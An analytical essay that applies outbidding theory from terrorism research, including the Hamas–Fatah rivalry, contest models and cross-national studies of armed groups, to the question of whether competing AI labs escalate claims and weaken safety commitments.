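# Outbidding among AI labs: do rivals for users, investors and talent escalate claims and cut safety commitments?

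## What outbidding means and how to test it on AI companies

Outbidding occurs when an organization escalates its actions or claims to win a shared audience's support away from its rivals. The term comes from the study of militant groups that fight the same enemy and depend on the same population for recruits, money and loyalty. When one group carries out a spectacular attack, its rivals risk looking timid and may attack too to keep their supporters. Companies that build advanced AI also compete with one another for the same supporters, though the comparison concerns only incentives and implies no moral likeness. Some critics describe a similar pattern among these companies, in which claims about the technology grow while promises about safety shrink. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen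 as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". Outbidding is only one of several incentives that could be at work.

### The theory and its conditions

Mia Bloom, a political scientist, gave the theory its best-known form in a 2004 article on Palestinian suicide bombing, subtitled "Public Support, Market Share, and Outbidding". Bloom argued that Palestinian organizations were competing to lead a disillusioned community, and that suicide attacks won support for the organizations that carried them out. Bloom wrote that such operations "boost the organizational profile of the groups using them", a claim that *Palestinian Suicide Bombing Revisited* (Brym and Araj, 2008) quotes and then disputes. *Restrained Insurgents* (2023) still describes outbidding as a struggle for market share, and adds that the support can come from outside patrons as well as from the local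 population.

In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), Kydd and Walter describe outbidding as one of five strategies, along with attrition, intimidation, provocation and spoiling peace deals, and treat all five as costly signaling. A costly signal persuades because an insincere actor would be unwilling to send it. Their example from diplomacy is Mikhail Gorbachev. Few people in the West believed his assurances of peaceful intent, since earlier Soviet leaders had given the same ones, but real arms reductions convinced them. Kydd and Walter write that a group that outbids is trying to convince its own side that it has more resolve than its rivals, and that the enemy "is only tangentially related to the strategic interaction". An attack can therefore serve its purpose even if it wins no concessions.

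According to Kydd and Walter, outbidding requires two or more parties competing to lead the same side and a population unsure which of them represents it best. People who knew exactly what each group wanted would back the one closest to their own views and would learn nothing new from violence. Because people are unsure, they worry about backing "sellouts", weak leaders who will settle with the enemy on poor terms, instead of "zealots", who will hold out.

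Kydd and Walter give three reasons why a population might prefer the zealot despite the risk of a war it might lose. A hard-line negotiator turns down deals that the public would accept, which may force the adversary to improve its offer. The adversary may be unwilling to compromise on any terms, in which case a fight is coming anyway. And leaders are tempted to settle once they hold office, so voters may pick someone more extreme than themselves to compensate. Where none of these reasons holds and the public recoils from the violence, a group that escalates loses support. Outbidding therefore requires several groups that share one audience, and that audience must be unsure which group serves it best and must reward escalation.

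Kydd and Walter propose remedies that each remove one of these conditions. A government can encourage its opponents to merge, which ends the competition but strengthens the opposition. Or it can grant concessions to the nonviolent groups, so that the audience sees that restraint gets results.

### The labs and their audiences

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Lawfare names all three among the companies whose rivalry may lower safety standards. Frontier labs compete for users, investors and researchers. Users, including businesses and government agencies, pay for access to the models. Investors fund chips and data centers, spending that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the most expensive infrastructure bet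 in history. Researchers supply expertise and can move from one lab to another.

Users, investors and researchers all face the kind of uncertainty that outbidding requires. Users can try a model but cannot easily tell how it will behave on new work. Investors are paying for earnings that are years away. A researcher who joins a lab for its caution cannot tell from outside whether its managers will stay cautious once delay becomes expensive. This resembles the worry about leaders who sell out in office.

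A lab can escalate by making a larger claim, such as a bolder forecast of when AI will outperform people or a more sweeping statement about a new model. It can also escalate by dropping or weakening a safety commitment, meaning a public promise to test, protect, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. A lab can weaken such a promise by narrowing it or by rewriting it so that it lapses when a rival moves ahead.

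Neither form is a close match for a militant attack as a signal. Militants who attack lose lives and face reprisals, whereas a lab gives up almost nothing by making a forecast and saves money by dropping a safety test. By Kydd and Walter's standard, most bold forecasts are cheap talk, and an audience that understood this would discount them. Dropping a commitment is a costly signal only if the lab loses something by it, such as the goodwill of researchers who joined because of the commitment. Restraint can be the more costly signal, because a lab that withholds a finished model gives up revenue. If cautious customers or researchers reward that restraint, rivals may raise their safeguards to compete, a pattern known as a race to the top.

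### A simple contest model

Economists study rivalries of this kind as contests. In a contest, people fight over something with weapons, lawyers or bribes instead of trading for it as they would in an ordinary market (Corchón, *The theory of contests*, 2007). Research on contests grew from Gordon Tullock's work on the pursuit of political favors. *A Formal Model of Outbidding* (Conrad and Spaniel, 2021) models competition between militant groups as a contest because support is limited, and because violence uses up resources, raises a group's own share of support and lowers every other group's.

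In the simplest version each rival chooses how much effort to spend and receives

payoff = V × own effort ÷ total effort − cost × own effort

Here V is the value of the whole audience's support, and the fraction is the share of that support the rival wins. No rival gets its effort back, whatever share it wins. For labs, effort means anything that draws the audience toward one of them, including claims, releases and advertising.

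Suppose V is 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and there are two rivals. If one spends x and the other spends e, the second gains V × x ÷ (e + x)² per unit from a small increase in effort. It should increase its effort until that gain equals the unit cost, which happens at e = √(V × x ÷ cost) − x. When x is 25, e = √2500 − 25 = 25. So if each spends 25, neither has a reason to change. Each wins half the prize, worth 50, and keeps 25 after costs. If each spent only 1, they would still split the audience equally and would keep 49 each, but either could then gain by spending more.

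By the same reasoning, five equal rivals would each put in 16 units. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general solution, which also covers unequal rivals and determines which of them stay out. When two rivals with a cost of 1 are already competing, a third joins only if its own cost is below 2. Above that, even its first unit of effort would cost more than it won. The table applies this solution to five cases with V at 100.

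| Rivals and their cost per unit | Effort | Total effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| Five, all at 1 | 16 each | 80 | 4 each |
| Two, at 4 and 1 | 4 and 16 | 20 | 4 and 64 |
| Two, at 0.25 and 1 | 64 and 16 | 80 | 64 and 4 |
| Two, at 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 | 200 | 25 and 25 |

Going from two rivals to five raises total effort from 50 to 80, while each rival's own effort falls from 25 to 16. Conrad and Spaniel reach the same result for militant groups. *The Terrorists' Marketplace*, their plainer account for the Modern War Institute, describes a new group whose attacks saturate the market. The older groups cut back because each attack now wins less support, but the newcomer's violence more than offsets the reduction. A lab might likewise tone down its own claims after a new competitor arrives even as claims across the industry escalate,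 in which case watching one company would give the wrong impression.

### Encouragement and discouragement

Competition can make a rival escalate more or less. *Tug of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2025), a study of Hamas and Fatah, distinguishes an encouragement effect, in which a rival escalates more because it has to fight harder to keep up, from a discouragement effect, in which it escalates less because it sees that it is outmatched. Gibilisco gave an everyday example in Caltech's *Modeling Violent Terrorism*. If the friend you run with doesn't turn up, you might take it easy, or you might use the chance to run as fast as you can.

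The table shows both effects. When one rival's cost stays at 1 and the other's falls from 4 to 1 and then to 0.25, the first rival's effort rises from 16 to 25 and then returns to 16. Against a weak opponent, the first rival already holds most of the audience and has little to gain from more effort. As the opponent draws level, each extra unit of effort wins more of the audience, so the first rival increases its effort. Once the opponent is far ahead, with an effort of 64, an extra unit wins very little, so the first rival cuts back. A rival also has this kind of advantage if it values the audience more or moves opinion further with each unit of effort.

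Field evidence partly supports this. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) examined 4,776 professional darts matches, in which the draw makes the gap in ability between opponents close to random. Weaker players performed worse as the gap widened, as the discouragement effect predicts. Stronger players did slightly better, although the theory predicts that they would ease off too. Darts scores measure performance, which depends only partly on effort, and Brox and Goller suggest that favorites may choke under the pressure of a close match. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a leading lab would relax merely because its rivals had fallen behind.

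The two effects also make outbidding hard to test by correlating competition with violence. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco show that the theory is consistent with a positive, a negative or no relationship between the two, which may help explain why studies across many countries disagree. This defends the theory against mixed results, but it also means that none of those correlations can support it. Testing the theory requires evidence on the order of events in a particular rivalry and the response of a particular audience.

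### Races to the bottom and real progress

In a race to the bottom, rivals lower their safeguards because each fears falling behind, so a lab might drop a safeguard even when no audience wants it to. Lawfare quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and warned that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes all of them to speed up.

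The contest model can show the difference. Suppose each unit of effort costs 1 with a safeguard and 0.25 without it. A lab that drops its safeguard alone raises its payoff from 25 to 64 and leaves its rival with 4. If the rival then drops its safeguard too, each lab exerts 100 units of effort and both payoffs return to 25. Each lab does better by dropping its safeguard, whatever the other does, so both lose the safeguard without raising their payoffs. This happens even though the audience responds only to effort and has no preference for the less careful lab. The size of the cost cut is arbitrary, but the labs would rank their choices the same way for any cut.

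Formal work on AI deployment attributes the pressure on firms to the value of being first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy too early, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies become more similar. In their model, firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of the research described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, says that the race becomes riskier as more firms join. The same research finds that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slower. Customers may well reward the firm that arrives first in such a race, but outbidding requires an audience that responds to the larger claim or the abandoned promise itself.

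Outbidding weakens when audiences become better informed or begin to reward restraint. A race to the bottom instead calls for an agreement or rule that binds every competitor, because a lab acting alone would only lose ground. Tegmark described this second problem when he told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Larger claims may also be true. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a version of Google's Gemini 3 "Deep Think" mode released in February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A company with that result can claim much more than before without exaggerating. A claim counts as escalation only when it goes beyond the evidence, or when a lab reframes it in response to a rival.

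### Four questions for each case

To find outbidding in a lab's conduct, one has to rule out these other explanations. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Did the rivals court the same audience?
2. Did a rival's move come first?
3. Did the lab then raise a claim or cut a commitment?
4. Did the audience reward it?

None of them requires knowing what executives privately intended. Brym and Araj point out that the intentions of militant leaders are hard to reconstruct because the record is fragmentary and often self-serving. Company statements have the same problems. Dates, successive versions of a safety policy, subscriptions, investment and hiring are easier to check.

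Two labs in the same industry do not necessarily share an audience, since one may depend on consumers and the other on large companies. Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because labs prepare releases and policy changes well before announcing them, even when the announcement comes the day after a rival's. Timing is stronger evidence when a lab cites the rival as its reason. Evidence that the audience rewarded the lab is the hardest to find, because new customers may have come for a better model without noticing the change in safety policy that accompanied it. If the audience did not respond, the lab may have made a bid that failed, or it may have been in a race to the bottom rather than outbidding.

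The questions are also poor at detecting discouragement. They can detect encouragement, when a lab answers a rival by escalating, but a discouraged lab may say less or turn to an audience where it has a better chance, and its announcements would not show that competition was the cause.

### Where the comparison is weak

AI labs sell products that users can compare. A user can give two models the same task in an afternoon, while a person choosing between militant groups may never learn which would have represented them better. Experience with the products reduces the uncertainty that outbidding depends on, at least for abilities that users can check. The contest model also has a fixed prize, but the AI market can grow, so one lab can gain a customer without another losing one. The model fits the competition for experienced researchers better, because a researcher who joins one lab is usually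 unavailable to the others.

Courts and regulators also raise the cost of inflated claims, because a company that misleads its investors or customers risks lawsuits and fines. In research on governments and militant recruitment, Conrad and Spaniel found that additional groups brought more violence, but that the increase was smaller where the state could police recruitment cheaply. The parallel is loose, because policing shrinks the pool of recruits the groups compete for, whereas a regulator makes certain kinds of competition more expensive. In the contest model, a smaller prize and a higher cost for everyone both reduce effort.

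Outsiders can also audit a lab by testing its models and comparing its conduct with its published policies, but how far they can do so is disputed. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York assembly member and critic of the industry, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or block proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits of labs. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Model Republic describes a disagreement over whether OpenAI had kept to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards in question applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the text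 unambiguous. There is no independent body to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

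## Hamas and Fatah

Outbidding theory grew out of the rivalry between the Palestinian organizations Fatah and Hamas. Fatah, a largely secular nationalist movement, had dominated the Palestine Liberation Organization since 1969. Hamas, an Islamist movement founded in 1987, rejected the Oslo peace accords that Fatah's leaders negotiated with Israel in the early 1990s. Both wanted the support of the same population, and violence was only one way to get it. *The strategic calculus of terrorism* (Clauset, Heger and colleagues, 2010) points out that Hamas also gained support by providing social services and by having less corrupt leaders than Fatah. To find out whether attacks won support, researchers have to separate their effect from other influences on Palestinian opinion.

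### Bloom's evidence

Bloom's case was the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000 after peace talks collapsed. The economy was in ruins, and the early optimism about the Oslo accords was gone. In a passage that Brym and Araj quote, Bloom wrote that every major suicide attack since November 2000 had raised support for the tactic and lowered support for the Palestinian Authority, the government that Fatah controlled. Militant Islamist groups also seemed to be winning over Palestinians who had backed no faction before.

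The order in which organizations took up suicide bombing fits this account. Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller Islamist group, carried out the first suicide bombing of the uprising on October 26, 2000. Hamas, which had introduced the tactic to the conflict in 1993, returned to it in 2001. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a secular Marxist group, began using it in October 2001. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, an armed group affiliated with Fatah, followed in January 2002. The table gives Brym and Araj's count of each organization's share of involvement in suicide bombings.

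| Year | Islamic Jihad | Hamas | Popular Front | al-Aqsa Brigades (Fatah) | Total involvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, from October 26 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| 2001 | 26% | 71% | 3% | 0% | 31 |
| 2002 | 24% | 22% | 8% | 45% | 49 |
| 2003 | 19% | 44% | 7% | 30% | 27 |
| 2004 | 16% | 32% | 11% | 37% | 19 |
| 2005, to July 12 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2 |

Fatah's affiliate carried out no suicide bombings in 2001 but the largest share of them in 2002. Hamas then regained the lead, and Fatah later took it back. Rivals trying to outdo each other could produce this pattern.

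Opinion also moved in the direction Bloom described, at least at first. Between July 2000 and July 2001, support for Fatah fell from 37% to 29%, while support for Hamas rose from 10% to 17%. Support for suicide bombing rose from 26% in March 1999 to 66% in December 2000. But groups had been involved in suicide bombings only twice by the end of 2000, so most of this increase came before the wave of attacks. Existing public support for the tactic gave the groups a reason to adopt it. Brym and Araj dispute the theory's further claim that bombing then won the groups more support.

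### The objection of Brym and Araj

Brym and Araj rechecked the polls Bloom used and corrected six errors in the recorded results. The most serious was a figure of 85% support for suicide bombing in September 2001. That number measured support for military operations other than suicide bombing, and no figure for suicide bombing exists for that month.

Brym and Araj also saw a contradiction in Bloom's argument. Bloom held that the bombings reduced support for Fatah and that groups gained support by bombing, yet Fatah's affiliate was responsible for nearly 30% of the bombings. The two claims are easier to reconcile than Brym and Araj allow, because a group could gain support from its own attacks and lose it because of its rivals' attacks. Either claim could still be false, and they tested both.

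Brym and Araj correlated the level of support in up to 13 polls between December 2000 and December 2004 with the number of suicide bombings in the preceding month. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation was −0.117 between Hamas's bombings and support for Hamas, 0.015 between Fatah's bombings and support for Fatah, and −0.033 between all bombings and support for Fatah. The only sizable correlation, 0.516, was between the number of bombings and support for suicide bombing itself, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

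These results undercut the claim that each major attack raised the popularity of the group behind it, but are weaker evidence that attacks had no effect. With 13 polls, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant by the standard Brym and Araj used, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Hamas's later success is harder to explain with the theory. After Fatah's leader, Yasser Arafat, died in November 2004, Hamas kept fairly closely to a ceasefire and its popularity continued to grow. In January 2006 it won 74 of the 132 seats in parliament after more than a year without a suicide bombing. An earlier wave of bombings from 1993 to 1997 had not helped Hamas much either, since its support stayed at 9 to 10% throughout.

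Brym and Araj think that Israeli repression explains the bombings better than outbidding does. In their view, militant groups weigh the harms and benefits of each tactic. Suicide bombing badly hurt the groups that used it, because it brought mass arrests, frozen bank accounts and the assassination of leaders. Groups turned to it when repression made their other tactics even more harmful to them.

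Their main evidence is that three groups' first bombings of the uprising followed Israeli killings of Palestinians. Israeli forces responded to the first riots with live ammunition and had killed 319 Palestinians by the end of 2000. Islamic Jihad implied that its October bombing was a response to the early deaths. The Popular Front's first bombing came seven weeks after Israel assassinated its leader, Abu Ali Mustafa. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades carried out their first on January 27, 2002, 13 days after Israel killed Raed al-Karmi, one of their militia leaders. The day after he was killed, his comrades were still telling the *New York Times* that they would avoid suicide attacks.

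This sequence is good evidence that repression triggered the bombings, but competition may still have influenced the choice of tactic. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades first avenged al-Karmi by ambushing soldiers, and their Islamist rivals were already using suicide bombing. We can't tell from the groups' statements whether it did, because promising revenge can also win over an angry public.

Brym and Araj add that Israeli pressure pushed the groups to cooperate. They calculate that 8% of suicide and guerrilla attacks between September 2000 and July 2005 involved participants from more than one organization, and they believe a larger share involved help with logistics. They also argue that the conflict united Palestinians, so that support for suicide bombing and support for Fatah rose and fell together. The correlation was 0.958, but it rests on only four polls, and the two kinds of support had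 moved in opposite directions in the second half of 2000. Brym and Araj still accept that outbidding may sometimes matter, alongside revenge and the wish to liberate territory or disrupt peace talks.

Studies with more detailed data found more support for Bloom. *Can Militants Use Violence to Win Public Support?* (Jaeger, Klor and colleagues, 2010) matched individual survey answers to the full list of Israeli deaths from 2000 to 2006 and found some evidence of outbidding. Clauset and colleagues found that competition and public support both affected the Palestinian groups' strategies, but that the relationships changed over time, which a single correlation for the whole period would not show.

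### A model of the rivalry

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco therefore began with a model of how two groups would behave if they used attacks to compete for popularity. They then fitted it to the record of Hamas and Fatah over the 300 months from January 1994 to December 2018.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco measure popularity using surveys by two Palestinian polling organizations, which asked people which group they trusted most, supported and would vote for. They combined the answers into one monthly index, in which a higher number means that Fatah is more popular relative to Hamas. A rise of one point corresponds to about 0.9 percentage points more trust in Fatah over Hamas. The index peaked at about 12.5 in January 1996, during the Oslo process, and reached its low of about −10.9 in August 2006, after Hamas won the election. The pollsters did not run surveys every month, so some monthly values are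 estimates that draw on surveys from other months.

In the model, each group decides every month whether to attack. Its payoff for that month is

u = βs + κa

Here u is the payoff, s is the popularity index, and a is 1 if the group attacks and 0 otherwise. β is the value the group places on one point of the index. It should be positive for Fatah and negative for Hamas, because Hamas is worse off when the index rises. κ is the group's loss from carrying out an attack, written as a negative number, and includes Israeli retaliation as well as spending on explosives. The model adds a random element, which only the group observes, for anything else that makes an attack more or less attractive that month.

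An attack costs the group something now and pays off only through later popularity:

expected s next month = γ₀ + γ₁ × s + Hamas effect × Hamas attack + Fatah effect × Fatah attack

γ₀ is a constant, and γ₁ is the fraction of current popularity that carries over to the next month. The two "attack" terms are again 1 or 0. The two "effect" terms are the number of points by which an attack moves the index, and they can vary with the groups' current popularity. If outbidding theory is right, a Hamas attack pulls the index down and a Fatah attack pulls it up, as in a tug of war. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco did not build these directions into the estimates, so the data could have shown that attacks cost a group support.

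The groups choose at the same time, and each allows for how likely the other is to attack now and in the future. The probability that a group attacks is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(value of attacking − value of not attacking))

where both values include the payoffs that the group expects in later months. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco first estimated how attacks moved the index. They then looked for the values of β and κ that made the actual sequence of attacks most likely, assuming each group responded rationally to the other. They inferred a group's costs from its overall tendency to attack, and how much it valued support from how that tendency varied with its popularity. The table gives their main estimates without signs.

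| | Hamas | Fatah |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained on the index after an attack | 0.21 | 1.04 |
| Value of one point | 0.0071 | 0.0005 |
| Cost of an attack | 0.95 | 2.46 |
| Average probability of attacking in a month | 42% | 11% |

The immediate return on an attack is tiny. For Hamas, it is 0.21 × 0.0071, or about 0.0015, in the following month, against a cost of 0.95. Popularity can still motivate attacks because gains do not fade on their own (the estimated carryover is 1.00) and the groups in the model value each month at 99.9% of the one before.

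Hamas loses less by attacking and cares more about popularity, so it attacks more often. But an attack by Fatah shifts public opinion about five times as much. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that surprise may be the reason, though they call this a conjecture because their model does not cover how individual Palestinians form their opinions. In their explanation, Palestinians expected Hamas to attack and learned little when it did. They learned more about Fatah's commitment when it attacked, because many had seen it as favoring peace or as corrupt and inept.

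### When competition encourages and discourages attacks

To measure the effect of competition, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco compared each group's estimated attack rate with the rate their model predicts if the group expects its rival never to attack. By this measure, competition with Hamas made Fatah 34% more violent, adding about three percentage points to its chance of attacking in a given month. Earlier scholars had expected this encouragement effect.

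Competition with Fatah affected Hamas differently over time. During the Oslo years, from January 1994 to September 2000, Hamas was about 4% less violent than if it had expected no attacks from Fatah. Polls in those years often put Fatah 30 points ahead, and each Fatah attack could move opinion further than a Hamas attack, so Hamas had little prospect of catching up. After Fatah lost its lead, competition encouraged violence by Hamas too. According to Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, it raised Hamas's chance of attacking in a given month by 18 percentage points during the Second Intifada and by 15 points after the 2006 election, compared with a decrease of only about one point in the Oslo years.

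A second exercise recalculated how both groups would behave if one became slightly more competitive. If Hamas's attacks became 1% more effective at moving opinion, Hamas would attack about 2% more often and Fatah about 1% more often. If Fatah's attacks became 1% more effective, both groups would attack about 2% less often. Making it easier for a group to attack, or raising the value it placed on popularity, had broadly similar effects.

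The results are opposite because the groups are unequal. One month of Fatah attacks can cancel about five months of Hamas attacks. When Hamas becomes more competitive, it threatens Fatah's support, and Fatah can win that support back effectively, so both groups attack more. When Fatah becomes more competitive, Hamas is less likely to keep any support it wins, so it attacks less. Fatah then has less to defend against and attacks less too. In the simple contest model, a rival with lower costs gained its larger share by putting in more effort, but in a rivalry that lasts for years, the prospect of a strong response can be enough to hold the other side back.

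Because of the same inequality, making attacks costlier can backfire. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco raised the cost of an attack by 0.13, roughly 15% of Hamas's cost and 5% of Fatah's, and averaged the results over all levels of popularity.

| Whose costs rise | Chance that Hamas attacks | Chance that Fatah attacks | Chance that either attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37% | 11% | 43% |
| Hamas only | 33% | 10% | 40% |
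| Fatah only | 46% | 10% | 51% |
| Both | 36% | 10% | 43% |

Raising only Hamas's costs reduces violence, but raising only Fatah's increases it because Hamas attacks more against a weakened rival. When both groups' costs rise, the two effects cancel and the overall chance of an attack stays at 43%.

### How well the model explains the attacks

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco compared their outbidding model with two alternatives. In the first, the groups do not compete for popularity, so their attack rates cannot change as opinion changes. The outbidding model fitted the data significantly better, although this is an easy test to pass because the rivalry changed so much over 25 years. In the second, called tit for tat, a group gains an extra benefit from attacking if its rival attacked in the previous month. The outbidding model assigned a higher probability than the tit-for-tat model to what the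 groups did in 182 of the 300 months, more than would be expected by chance.

Neither alternative includes Israel, so the comparison does not test Brym and Araj's preferred explanation. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that accounting for Palestinian deaths at the hands of Israeli forces, or for the uprising itself, made little difference to their estimates of how attacks change opinion. But they could not include repression in their model of the groups' decisions because they lacked monthly data on Israeli actions against each group. Repression could therefore still account for some of the violence that they attribute to competition.

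The evidence that the groups valued popularity is also weaker than the evidence that attacks moved opinion. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco report estimates of the value of popularity that are each only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, using standard errors that allow for uncertainty in the first step of the estimation. They do reject the hypothesis that neither group valued popularity.

The model also fails to predict a cluster of Hamas attacks in the mid-1990s, when Hamas's popularity was near its lowest. Kydd and Walter attribute some of these attacks to spoiling, an attempt to wreck the peace process. The attacks are hard to reconcile with the discouragement result, because the estimate that Hamas was holding back comes from the same years. No historical record can confirm that estimate directly, since it depends on what Hamas would have done if Fatah had never attacked.

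Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco say they cannot explain why the two groups differ in their costs, effectiveness and the value they place on support, which the model takes as given. A study of two groups in one conflict also cannot show what makes such differences large enough to discourage violence elsewhere. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco claim only that these data do not make it easy to dismiss outbidding as an explanation for the attacks, not that it is the best explanation or that it explains all of them.

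### What could count against the theory

A correlation between competition and violence cannot settle whether groups are outbidding each other. Suppose a government raised the cost of attacks for both Hamas and Fatah, and a researcher then looked for a link between that cost and the total number of attacks. In the model, the researcher would find none, even though competition was influencing both groups. Weaker competition would have coincided with less violence if the policy had affected only Hamas, and with more if it had affected only Fatah.

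Scholars have treated negative correlations between competition and violence as a problem for outbidding theory. In *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint*, Polo and Welsh (2024) argue that groups in extreme competition direct a smaller share of their attacks at civilians because they fight their rivals directly instead of outbidding them. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco reply that competition for support can reduce violence on its own, as it did for Hamas in the Oslo years. The negative correlation is consistent with both explanations, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

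Outbidding theory is hard to refute using correlations alone because it can fit any correlation between violence and competition. Gibilisco told Caltech that this difficulty was the reason for building a model. The model depends on narrower claims that the data could have contradicted: that the groups wanted popularity, and that attacks raised the popularity of the group that carried them out. If the polls had shown Fatah losing support after its own attacks, outbidding would have been a poor explanation for those attacks, however closely violence and competition were correlated.

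The Palestinian case raises the question of whether an AI lab behaved differently when it was ahead of its rivals than when it was behind. A lab's reputation may also affect how strongly audiences respond. If Fatah's attacks moved opinion further because people did not expect them, a bold claim from a lab known for caution might persuade more people than the same claim from a lab that often makes bold claims.

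## Tests across many armed groups

Political scientists have also looked for outbidding beyond Hamas and Fatah, in data on hundreds of armed groups. Most use the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks since 1970 maintained by researchers at the University of Maryland. Some studies find more violence where there is more competition, while others find less violence or no clear difference.

### Counting the groups

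The simplest test is whether countries with more armed groups have more attacks. In *More Combatant Groups, More Terror?*, Findley and Young (2012) ran this test on terrorism worldwide from 1970 to 2004. They measured competition by the number of groups active in a country each year and compared it with the number of attacks. They found scant support for the theory in suicide attacks, the tactic Bloom had written about, and even less in terrorist attacks of all kinds. They warn against generalizing from a limited set of cases.

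Conrad and Spaniel (2021), in *The Evidence*, also counted groups, in every country from 1970 to 2015, and got a different answer. Countries with more militant groups had significantly more violence in total, but violence per group fell on average as the number of groups rose. Their contest model predicts both results. They also found that in Northeast India's insurgency since 2009, groups reduced their own violence as violence in the region increased, because each attack took more resources and achieved less.

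Researchers studying the same conflict could therefore find that competition increases violence if they count attacks by country, but reduces it if they count attacks by group.

### Competition within one ideology

A simple count treats any two groups in a country as competitors. Nemeth (2013), in *The Effect of Competition on Terrorist Group Operations*, argued that a communist group competes for recruits with other communists, and hardly at all with religious militants. Nemeth therefore sorted the groups in each country into nationalist, religious, left-wing and right-wing markets. The measure of competition came from economics, where regulators use a version of it to judge mergers:

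competition = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one group's share of the attacks in its market. A market where two groups each carry out half of the attacks scores 2. If one of them carries out 90%, the score falls to about 1.2, close to a monopoly's score of 1.

Nemeth built a data set of 27,586 domestic attacks by 361 organizations and analyzed how many attacks each group carried out per year from 1970 to 1997. When competition rose by one standard deviation, roughly the effect of adding one group, each group carried out about seven fewer attacks a year. Nemeth attributes the drop to free-riding. Groups with the same goal all benefit when any of them advances it, so each is tempted to leave the risk and expense to the others.

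Nemeth nevertheless presents the study as support for outbidding. Bloom had expected outbidding only where the public accepts violence. In Nemeth's results, competition reduces attacks slightly less in such places, but the difference is not statistically significant. Nemeth also reports that religious and nationalist groups responded to competition with more terrorism, but the coefficients are hard to reconcile with this. For nationalist groups, they imply fewer attacks under competition at every level of public acceptance in the data. For religious groups, they imply more attacks only where acceptance is very high, outside the range where Nemeth found a significant effect.

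Nemeth's measure of competition may also push the result downward, because it is calculated from attacks, which are also the outcome. When one group escalates far beyond its rivals, it accounts for a larger share of the attacks, and its market looks less competitive. When no group in a market carried out an attack during a year, Nemeth gave each an equal share, so a lull counted as intense competition. Nemeth compared attacks in each year with competition in the year before, but that only partly solves the problem, since violent and quiet periods often last longer than a year.

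### Competition and the severity of attacks

Conrad and Greene (2015), in *Competition, Differentiation, and the Severity of Terrorist Attacks*, argued that earlier researchers had studied the wrong outcome. Most terrorist attacks receive no media coverage, and in a crowded conflict one more ordinary attack does little for a group's reputation, so a group that wants to stand out has to do something more shocking. They compare this to product differentiation, where a firm with a distinctive product can raise its price without losing many customers. Similarly, a militant group known for shocking attacks should keep its supporters through a setback such as the death of a leader.

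They ranked attacks by target and by method, on scales where 0 meant no attacks.

| Level | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure | Attacks on infrastructure, unarmed assaults |
| 2 | Police, soldiers, officials, other militants | Hostage-takings, hijackings |
| 3 | Civilians | Assassinations, armed assaults, bombings |

Each country's score for a year was the most severe level that any attack there reached. The sample contained 3,043 country-years from 1981 to 2004, and the main measure of competition was again the number of active groups. One additional terrorist group multiplied the odds of a higher level of target severity by 2.08 and of method severity by 1.73. If a country had a 50% chance of reaching a given level of target severity, one more group would raise that chance to about 68%.

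Part of this increase comes from comparing country-years that had attacks with those that had none. About 45% of the country-years had no attacks, and when Conrad and Greene left those out, an additional group raised the odds for targets by 52%, down from 108%. Scoring each country by its worst attack is also a problem, because more groups usually means more attacks, and so more chances that at least one will hit civilians, even if no group changes its methods. Conrad and Greene controlled for each country's average number of attacks since 1970, which should remove some of this effect.

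The database names no perpetrator for more than 41% of attacks, so they could not tell which groups had changed their behavior. They therefore ran a smaller test on ethnic political organizations in the Middle East and North Africa between 1980 and 2004. Individual organizations chose more severe targets when more terrorist groups were active, but each additional group raised the odds of this by only about 8%.

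### When rivals fight each other

The number of groups in a country doesn't show how they treat one another. In *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint*, Polo and Welsh looked at groups that attacked other groups. They begin with Afghanistan, where the Taliban became less likely to target civilians when its fighting with its main rival, the Islamic State's local branch, was most intense. Yet when that branch bombed Kabul airport in August 2021, killing at least 170 Afghan civilians and 13 American service members, commentators attributed the escalation to the rivalry.

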